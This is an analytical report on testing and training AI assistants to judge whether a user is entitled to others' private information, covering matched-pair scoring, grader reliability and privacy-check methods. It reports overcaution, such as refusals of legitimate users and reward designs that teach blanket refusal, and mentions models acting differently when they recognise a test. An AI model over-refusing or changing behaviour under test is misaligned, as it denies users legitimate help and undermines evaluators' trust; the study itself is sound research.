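Recording only "helped" or "refused" would not show whether an answer was redacted or vague. Before the test, the researcher should list what a good answer must contain. A summary of the siblings' chat might need four facts: the scan is now on Tuesday, the sister is driving, the brother is paying the deposit, and nobody has told the mother the cost. An answer that gives two of them gets half marks, even if it is polite and well written. If the assistant demands proof of everyone's consent, it gets no marks until it supplies the summary.

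The same list doesn't work for the illegitimate half, where the assistant could do harm by revealing a single fact. There the grader should record what the user learned or gained from the reply, such as an explanation of a message they had not understood. If the assistant declines to interpret the chat but suggests asking the cousin about it, the grader should count the answer as correct. The grader should separately note any accusation the assistant made against the user that the evidence doesn't support.

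To calculate pair scores, the researcher has to turn these grades into passes and failures, for example by passing any summary that includes at least three of the four facts. Publishing the original grades as well would show whether a model failed because it refused or because its summary was one fact short.

### Scoring 100 pairs

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs of requests, and the assistant should help with one request in each pair and decline the other. An assistant that always helps gets 100 of the 200 requests right, and so does one that always refuses. Both have a pair score of 0%, because the pair score is the share of pairs in which the assistant gets both requests right.

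A model might correctly judge 80 of the legitimate cases and 70 of the illegitimate ones, including both cases in 60 pairs. Its answers would divide as follows.

| | Declines the illegitimate request | Helps with the illegitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps with the legitimate request** | 60 pairs | 20 pairs |
| **Refuses the legitimate request** | 10 pairs | 10 pairs |

Its pair score is 60%. A second measure, the discrimination score, adds the two success rates and subtracts one:

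D = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

A perfect model scores 1. A model whose refusals have nothing to do with standing, such as one that always helps or always refuses, scores 0 however cautious it is. Statisticians call this measure Youden's index and use it to evaluate medical tests, which also have to classify both the sick and the healthy correctly.

In the table, the model gave the same response to both halves of 30 pairs, which add nothing to D. It was right on both halves of 60 pairs and wrong on both halves of 10, so D is (60 − 10) / 100. A researcher should read those 10 pairs first, because in them the model refused the user it should have helped and helped the one it should have refused.

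Both scores are useful because each can mislead when used alone. A model that decides each request by coin toss gets both halves right in about 25% of the pairs, although its discrimination score (D) is about 0. D depends only on the two success rates, so it doesn't show which changes in standing the model missed.

With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the pair score and 0.13 for D, so the test could not reliably separate this model from one with a pair score of 65%. Running the same pairs several times would show how consistent the model is, but it would not replace a wider range of chats. For instance, Ebead and colleagues report error ranges that treat repeated runs of one scenario as independent, and these ranges are little help in judging whether the results would hold in new scenarios.

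Their counts show why a discrimination score is useful. In the conversations where the information was needed, the holder correctly withheld it in 11 of the 27 cases where the asker was not entitled to it and correctly shared it in all 27 where the asker was, so D = 11/27 + 27/27 − 1, or about 0.41. When the researchers gave the holder a sceptical disposition, it correctly withheld the information in 15 cases but correctly shared it in only 22, so D was about 0.37. Scepticism prevented four wrong disclosures and caused five wrong refusals. The scenarios weren't matched pairs and the numbers are small, but there is no sign that the sceptical holder was better at telling who was entitled to the information.

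A model that scores reasonably well on the test can still serve users badly, because legitimate users are probably far more common in practice than in the test. In the earlier example, 990 participants and 10 outsiders each paste a family chat. A model with the success rates above would refuse 198 of the participants and stop 7 of the outsiders. For low-risk tasks such as summaries, a developer should therefore require a much higher success rate on the legitimate half of the test, and report the results for each task separately.

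### What could make the scores misleading

#### Artificial cases

Language models wrote most of the material in the recent benchmarks. Ruzzetti and colleagues warn that their conversations may be more clearly structured than real group chats, with less noise and fewer changes of topic. A real family chat might call a diagnosis "the thing" and refer to a photograph that nobody has pasted. An assistant that does well on tidy transcripts may lose track of who is who in a real chat.

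A researcher who used real chats would need permission from everyone in them. One solution is to recruit whole families or groups of friends who agree to contribute a conversation, although such people may be unusually relaxed about privacy. Another is to have volunteers act out a situation over several days on their own phones. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), which tested form-filling assistants on artificial data, also names experiments with people as the next step.

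A test built from real text can still be too easy. Cheng and colleagues first tried inserting improper requests into real conversations, but models spotted them easily because they stood out from the harmless text around them. Both halves of a matched pair have the same surrounding text, so models can't use that clue.

#### Models as graders

Grading thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so researchers often have another language model do it. The grader that Fu and colleagues used agreed with people on 83% to 91% of decisions, and the pair of graders that Gupta and colleagues used agreed with the human majority on 88.7%. Graders with these agreement rates can detect large differences between models but can miss small ones.

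Suppose a grader mislabels a random 10% of replies, marking help as refusal or refusal as help. The model in the worked example would then appear to be right on 74% of the legitimate cases and 66% of the illegitimate ones, and its discrimination score would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

Systematic grading errors are worse than random ones. A grader that shares the tested model's biases may accept a needless redaction as good privacy practice. Fu and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.2, to generate their cases and grade the replies, while Gupta and colleagues chose graders from different model families than the ones they tested. Simple text matching avoids these biases but misses hints, such as a reply that names a cancer hospital instead of the disease. Ebead and colleagues combined text matching with a model's judgment and required a person to check the conversation when the two disagreed,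 which seems sensible. People should also grade a random sample of the replies on which the two methods agree, because both can miss the same hint.

#### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The nearest evidence in this field comes from simulations by Ebead and colleagues, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters. It called the set-up a social engineering attack (an attempt to trick someone into giving up information), even in a scenario where a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. The refusal doesn't prove that the model thought it was being tested, but the model was clearly reacting to the set-up rather than to the employee's right to the details.

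Test cases can resemble each other in ways that real requests don't, for example by always having three speakers, one secret and a convenient remark about the user's identity. A researcher can make them harder to recognize by placing them in longer conversations about ordinary things, and can check whether this worked by asking other models to tell test cases from real requests. Matched pairs reduce the problem, since both halves look equally artificial. If a model refuses more often because it suspects a test, it will do better on the illegitimate cases but worse on the legitimate ones. Pairs don't help if the model recognizes the design and looks for the cue.

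#### Norms that differ between cultures

Shao and colleagues based their cases on norms in the United States, and Ruzzetti and colleagues tested only English conversations in workplaces. Family norms can differ more than workplace norms. In some families, relatives learn about a serious diagnosis before the patient does and decide together what to say, which other families would consider a grave betrayal. Whether an assistant should help a son write to his uncles about his mother's illness might therefore depend on the family's norms.

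*Capable but Careless* recommends adapting both the scenarios and the norms to the people who will use a system. For matched pairs, that means collecting answers separately in each population and publishing separate scores, because an average could hide that a model gets 90% of the pairs right by one country's standards and 50% by another's. The chats need to be adapted as well as translated, because a cue such as a shared family phone may suggest snooping in one place and be ordinary in another.

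## How the judgment can be trained

A developer whose assistant does badly on such a test can change its instructions, make it check its plans before it acts, or retrain the model. Researchers have tried all three to reduce leakage, but nobody seems to have tried to teach a model which users have standing.

### Checks before the assistant shares anything

Telling a model in its prompt to protect privacy does little. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a study in which such prompts made models share everything or nothing.

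Models do better when they have to consider each piece of information separately. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built assistants that fill in online forms. Each assistant received a form and an invented person's profile, with facts under 51 headings such as date of birth and social security number. Human annotators had marked which fields were appropriate to fill in.

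The simplest assistant was a single model instructed to leave inappropriate fields blank. In the other designs, a supervisor ruled on each field, and a separate filler never saw the rejected fields. One supervisor gave only a yes or no, and another gave its reasons first. The most elaborate one began by writing an "information flow card" for each field, which set out who was involved, what the information was and what it was for.

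The researchers measured the share of appropriate fields that an assistant filled in correctly, and the share of inappropriate fields that it filled in at all. The assistant with the flow cards did best on both. But a form is an easy case because the blanks and the facts are all labeled, while in the siblings' chat, the mother's diagnosis may be half a sentence in a message about parking.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which applies the same idea to messages. Within one prompt, the model lists the information flows its reply would create, marks each one "allow" or "withhold" with a reason, and applies any extra guidelines, such as keeping phone numbers private, before writing the reply. On PrivacyLens, the benchmark of agents' messages, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Microsoft reports that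 the agents could still complete their tasks, but gives no completion rates.

The check helped less in longer workflows. When OpenAI's o3 worked in live apps, PrivacyChecker reduced leakage from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% with three. Fixed guidelines can also bring back over-refusal. A guideline to keep phone numbers private would stop the assistant from making the alumni spreadsheet, whose purpose is to list phone numbers.

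### PrivacyFlow

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests a more thorough check and introduces a benchmark, PrivacyBench, with 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences of about six each. An agent works through an invented user's email, calendar and notes while new messages keep arriving. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and the agent can complete every task without telling anyone else.

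PrivacyFlow makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent first rates how sensitive the information is, with facts about third parties in the top category. It then plans which pieces of information will go to whom, and records who created each piece and why. Next, it simulates what each recipient could work out from the message and what they already know. Finally, it compares the planned flows with the norms of the setting the information came from, and decides to go ahead, revise the plan, block the action or ask the user. The simulation might catch a note telling the neighbour that the family is "taking Mum to the Marsden".

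The table shows results with and without PrivacyFlow. The task score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent did what the user wanted.

| Model | Tasks with a leak | Sequences with no leak | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% → 3.4% | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% → 6.6% | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 |
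| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% → 4.9% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% → 9.3% | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

A plain privacy instruction did much worse than PrivacyFlow. Both lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task score to 0.76, but the instruction left its leakage unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more often with the instruction than without it.

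PrivacyFlow lowered task scores mostly on tasks where there was no leak to prevent. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it introduced 240 new task failures, and 201 of them were on tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without it. In 178 of those 201, the agent did only part of the job, usually because its plan left out a detail the recipient needed.

PrivacyFlow also made some agents ask too often. GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89% of tasks. If approved consultations count as successes, 98% of its sequences passed, but the "user" was another model that agreed to almost everything. The planning made Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs take 3.9 times as long. PrivacyFlow also blocks high-risk flows of third-party information however useful, so it might block the summary for the nurse who coordinates the mother's care.

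Some designs enforce rules outside the model that does the work. AirGapAgent gives an agent only the data its task requires, and FIDES attaches confidentiality labels to data. Somebody still has to decide what data a task requires or who may see which data.

### Reinforcement learning

Checks like these add work to every request and leave the model unchanged. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried to change the model through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

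GPT-4 wrote 729 examples. Each began with a setting (email or chat), one of ten domains such as healthcare or family, and a transmission principle (confidentiality, proportionality or consent). GPT-4 turned these into a short scenario that listed which information the task required and which it forbade. It then expanded the scenario into realistic user data that mixed both kinds. The headings in the data were neutral, so the model being trained couldn't just look for the word "private".

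In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) gives the example of a student who emails a tutoring centre for help. The email should include her name, course and trouble with integrals, but not her home address, her uncle's illness or the C− in her last exam.

The reward function searches the answer for a keyword from each item. If A is the set of required items and D the set of forbidden ones, the reward is

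R = (share of A in the answer) − (share of D in the answer).

An answer must give its reasoning first and the message second, or it scores −1. An email with all three required items and a mention of the uncle scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An email that includes everything or nothing scores 0. The formula has the same form as the discrimination score for matched pairs.

Training compares each answer with the others in its group. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

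(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose four drafts score 1, 2/3, 0 and 0, and the one that scores 2/3 mentions the uncle. The mean is about 0.42, so training reinforces the first two drafts. Once most drafts score 1, the draft that mentions the uncle falls below the mean and training discourages it.

Lan and colleagues trained six small open models on 590 of the examples, used 66 to choose the best version of each, and kept 73 for testing. The table shows the share of test answers that left out all forbidden information, that included all required information, and that did both, before and after training. The last column shows leakage on PrivacyLens, where they tested four of the models.

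| Model | Nothing forbidden | Everything required | Both | PrivacyLens leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.5% → 59.4% | 35.9% → 43.7% | 4.7% → 26.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.2% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 51.6% | 12.5% → 28.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% | 50.3% → 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6% → 78.1% | 67.2% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% | 52.9% → 33.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% → 89.1% | 67.3% → 82.8% | 24.5% → 73.4% | 47.9% → 31.1% |
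| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% → 79.7% | 64.3% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% | 18.2% → 18.5% |

The transfer to PrivacyLens matters more than the gains on the researchers' own test, because PrivacyLens has human annotations, longer contexts and agents that use tools. Three of the four models leaked much less, and their helpfulness scores barely changed. Llama leaked little from the start, mainly because it was seldom helpful, but among its helpful answers, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

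The researchers also tried having the models reason about contextual integrity without training. For Mistral, this reduced leakage to 28.8%, slightly lower than with training, but its helpfulness dropped from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. With training, helpfulness was 1.84.

Lan also reports results for the 7B Qwen model on ConfAIde's meeting summaries. Before training, 80% of its summaries leaked the secret and 10% omitted something people needed. After training, 30% leaked the secret and 15% omitted something needed.

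A reward based on keywords is easy to check but misses hints, as text matching does in grading. The training data also include no cases where the user's standing is in doubt. In one example, a professor must not name students who haven't agreed to it, but the professor is clearly meant to have their feedback.

### Learning from what an opponent can infer

A second model can catch hints that keyword matching misses. In *Loyal Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues trained agents to protect their user from someone with opposing interests. Agents need this training because even strong models disclose too much. For example, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget while negotiating a rental.

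During training, the agent replies to the opponent, and a second model playing the opponent reads the reply and tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts. This opponent has never seen the private record, so whatever it gets right must have come from the conversation. A judge then scores the reply:

R = U − 0.5L,

where U is how far the reply advances the principal's task and L is the share of private facts the opponent could recover, weighted by how damaging they are. If the opponent works out a budget with weight 3 but not a moving date with weight 1, L is 3/4. A reply that fully serves the task then earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

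Huang and colleagues built 10,298 cases, including some that train agents to resist manipulated evidence. In single exchanges, training reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters and raised their task scores by up to 11 points. The researchers warn that fixed rules may suppress information that a task needs. Rewarding task progress helps prevent this.

The method has two limits for third-party content. The opponent knows only the conversation, whereas the neighbour has known the family for years and can infer more from the same note. Huang and colleagues also assume that the principal is legitimate. If the cousin is the user, then the cousin is the principal, and a loyal agent would serve them well.

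### Learning the reasons for a rule

A reward indicates which of a model's answers was better but not why. Training from written principles is meant to supply the reason. The developer writes down a rule and its purpose, has the model reason from that text about particular cases, and reinforces the answers that apply the purpose correctly. If this works, the model can handle cases that the developer didn't write down.

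A model that had learned the purpose of the privacy rule would help the sibling with the chat. It should also be careful with the note to the neighbour, even if nothing in the note looks private.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 with this kind of judgment in mind. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles. The methods are still only planned, so it isn't yet known how well they would work on a pasted chat.

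The plans depend on good examples, so Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers matters here too. Suppose an angry stranger asks a model to find a nurse's home address so he can confront her. The model should refuse, but the example doesn't show whether the decisive reason is that he is angry, that the address is private or that the model would have to look it up. Two more examples would help to separate these reasons. The model should help if the nurse's sister pastes in the address and asks for directions, but it should still refuse if a polite stranger asks it to find the address.

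The Model Spec is also a public document, so easy examples are useful for showing readers what OpenAI intends. Mowshowitz's criticism of them is stronger if OpenAI trains on them, because a model can get every easy case right for the wrong reason.

Teaching a model good reasons may not change what it does. Shao and colleagues found that models answered questions about privacy well but then leaked the same information in the messages they wrote. Training therefore has to reward the content of the final message as well as the reasoning before it.

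### A proposal for teaching standing

The methods above assume that the user is entitled to the information and then control where it goes next. The training set and reward described here are a proposal for teaching an assistant to judge the user's standing, which nobody appears to have tried.

The smallest change would keep the reward Lan and colleagues used but make the lists of required and forbidden content depend on who is asking. The training set would then contain groups of cases built on the same material. The table shows one group, in which every user uploads the same hospital letter addressed to a Mr Okafor.

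| What the user writes | Right answer |
|---|---|
| "My father asked me to explain this letter to him." | explain it |
| The same, but the letter has a patient number and a "confidential" stamp | explain it |
| "What does this letter mean?" | explain it |
| "This came through my door by mistake. What's wrong with him?" | don't interpret it; say how to return it |
| "This came through my door by mistake. How do I get it back to him?" | say how to return it |
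| "My father asked me to explain this. Write a post about it for our street's group chat." | explain it; ask whether he has agreed to the post |

The second case teaches the model to ignore the stamp. The last two "by mistake" cases differ only in the task, so the model can't learn to refuse whenever a user mentions a mistake. The third case gives no evidence about the user, and the model should learn that this is normal.

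The reward for each answer could be

R = u − kg − m.

Here u is the share of the proper help that the answer gives, g is the share of the improper help it gives, and k is the weight on improper help. The last term, m, is a small deduction for accusing the user without evidence or demanding proof that nobody can check.

The weight k should depend on the task. If p is the chance that the user lacks standing, helping scores higher than refusing when (1 − p) − pk > 0, which means p < 1/(1 + k). This matches the earlier threshold, b / (b + hc), if k = hc/b. With the earlier illustrative numbers, k would be 2 for drafting a reply and 20 for sending a message to someone new.

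### Why a reward for withholding teaches refusal

Suppose a developer worries only about leaks and uses R = −g, which penalizes improper help and gives no credit for proper help. The table compares this with the fuller reward for two of the Okafor requests, the son's request and the neighbour's question about what is wrong with him. For simplicity, k is 1 and m is 0. The third model gives the right answer 90% of the time. When it makes a mistake, it refuses the son or interprets the letter for the neighbour.

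| Model | Average reward for withholding alone | Average reward that counts both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the letter to both | −0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses both | 0 | 0 |
| Right 90% of the time | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |

If training rewards only withholding, the model that is right 90% of the time could improve its score by refusing everyone. A perfect model would score no better than one that always refuses, and refusing is much easier to learn. Under the fuller reward, a model that refuses everyone and a model that explains to everyone both score far below the model that is right 90% of the time.

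Lan's experiments with the weights fit this account. Even when forbidden information counted four times as much as required information, 68.8% of the 7B Qwen model's answers included everything required. All five settings that Lan reports gave some credit for required information, so they don't show how quickly a model would collapse into refusal without it.

Groups of contrasting cases contain far more improper requests than real life does, so a model trained on them could overestimate how often real requests are improper. Suppose a weak cue, such as an account name that matches nobody in the chat, is twice as common among outsiders as among participants. If half the users in training are outsiders, two thirds of those with the cue are outsiders, and the model should refuse to draft replies for them. But if 1% of real users are outsiders, only about 2% of those with the cue are, and the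 model should help.

A developer could correct this by adding many ordinary requests that contain weak cues but where the right answer is to help, or by giving each improper case less weight. Strong evidence, such as a user saying they read a letter without permission, should still change the answer.

### Who should label the disputed cases

Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce both their examples and their labels, and they name human annotation as a next step. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has 3,516 human annotations, made by 599 people, on 1,350 cases in which current models leak. The researchers gave these annotations and the annotators' explanations to a model that graded new answers to the same prompts, and its judgments became more reliable. Small open agents trained with these grades came closer to human norms and also scored better on existing privacy benchmarks.

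The annotators' explanations would be especially useful for judging standing. One annotator may object to a summary because the user should not have been reading the chat, and another because the chat contains a surname. If a developer kept only the votes, both objections would count equally, and the model would learn from the second to treat a surname as a reason to refuse, which is the shortcut that makes it refuse the sibling.

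PrivacyAlign has fewer than three annotations per case on average, which is too few to show how far people disagree. The choice of annotators can also decide the answer. Suppose that 70% of people who use assistants approve of a certain request, but only 40% of people who imagine being the sister do. In a panel of 300 people from the first group and 100 from the second, 62.5% would approve. If the group sizes were reversed, only 47.5% would approve, which is no longer a majority.

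Training therefore needs separate answers from each group, as the matched-pair test does. The groups' answer can serve as the label when they agree, but when they disagree, the reward could favour a limited response that most people in each group accept, such as describing what a husband's messages contain without declaring an affair. If no such response exists, the company has to choose and should publish its choice with the reasons. With a majority vote, the company would still be making that choice when it selected the panel, but less visibly.

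For the most dangerous requests, such as finding out where a former partner now lives, the judgment of people with relevant experience should count for more than the majority view among annotators. A domestic-abuse adviser may know that a particular harmless-looking question often comes before violence, which most annotators have no way of knowing.

### Could users learn to fake the cues?

Users would certainly learn some of them. "My father asked me to explain this" takes a few seconds to type, and people share phrases that work. In the earlier example of 1,000 pasted chats, 396 of the 990 participants said which person they were, and 2 of the 10 outsiders falsely claimed to be one. If 9 of the 10 outsiders learned to make the claim, they would be 9 of the 405 claimants, or 2.2%, which is more than their 1% share of all users. The claim would then be slight evidence against the person making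 it, but a model trained on older conversations would still count it in the user's favor.

Users would also admit less often how they got the material. If the assistant tells the neighbour that it won't interpret the letter because it was delivered by mistake, the neighbour can start a new conversation without mentioning the mistake. Hiding the reason would be worse, because an honest user could no longer correct the assistant's misunderstanding.

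Developers could adapt the method of Huang and colleagues by having a second model play an outsider who tries to talk the assistant into helping. The training would also need honest users who say the same things, or the assistant would learn to distrust anyone who explains themselves. When an honest request and a dishonest one are identical, training can't teach the assistant to tell them apart, so it needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as email headers.
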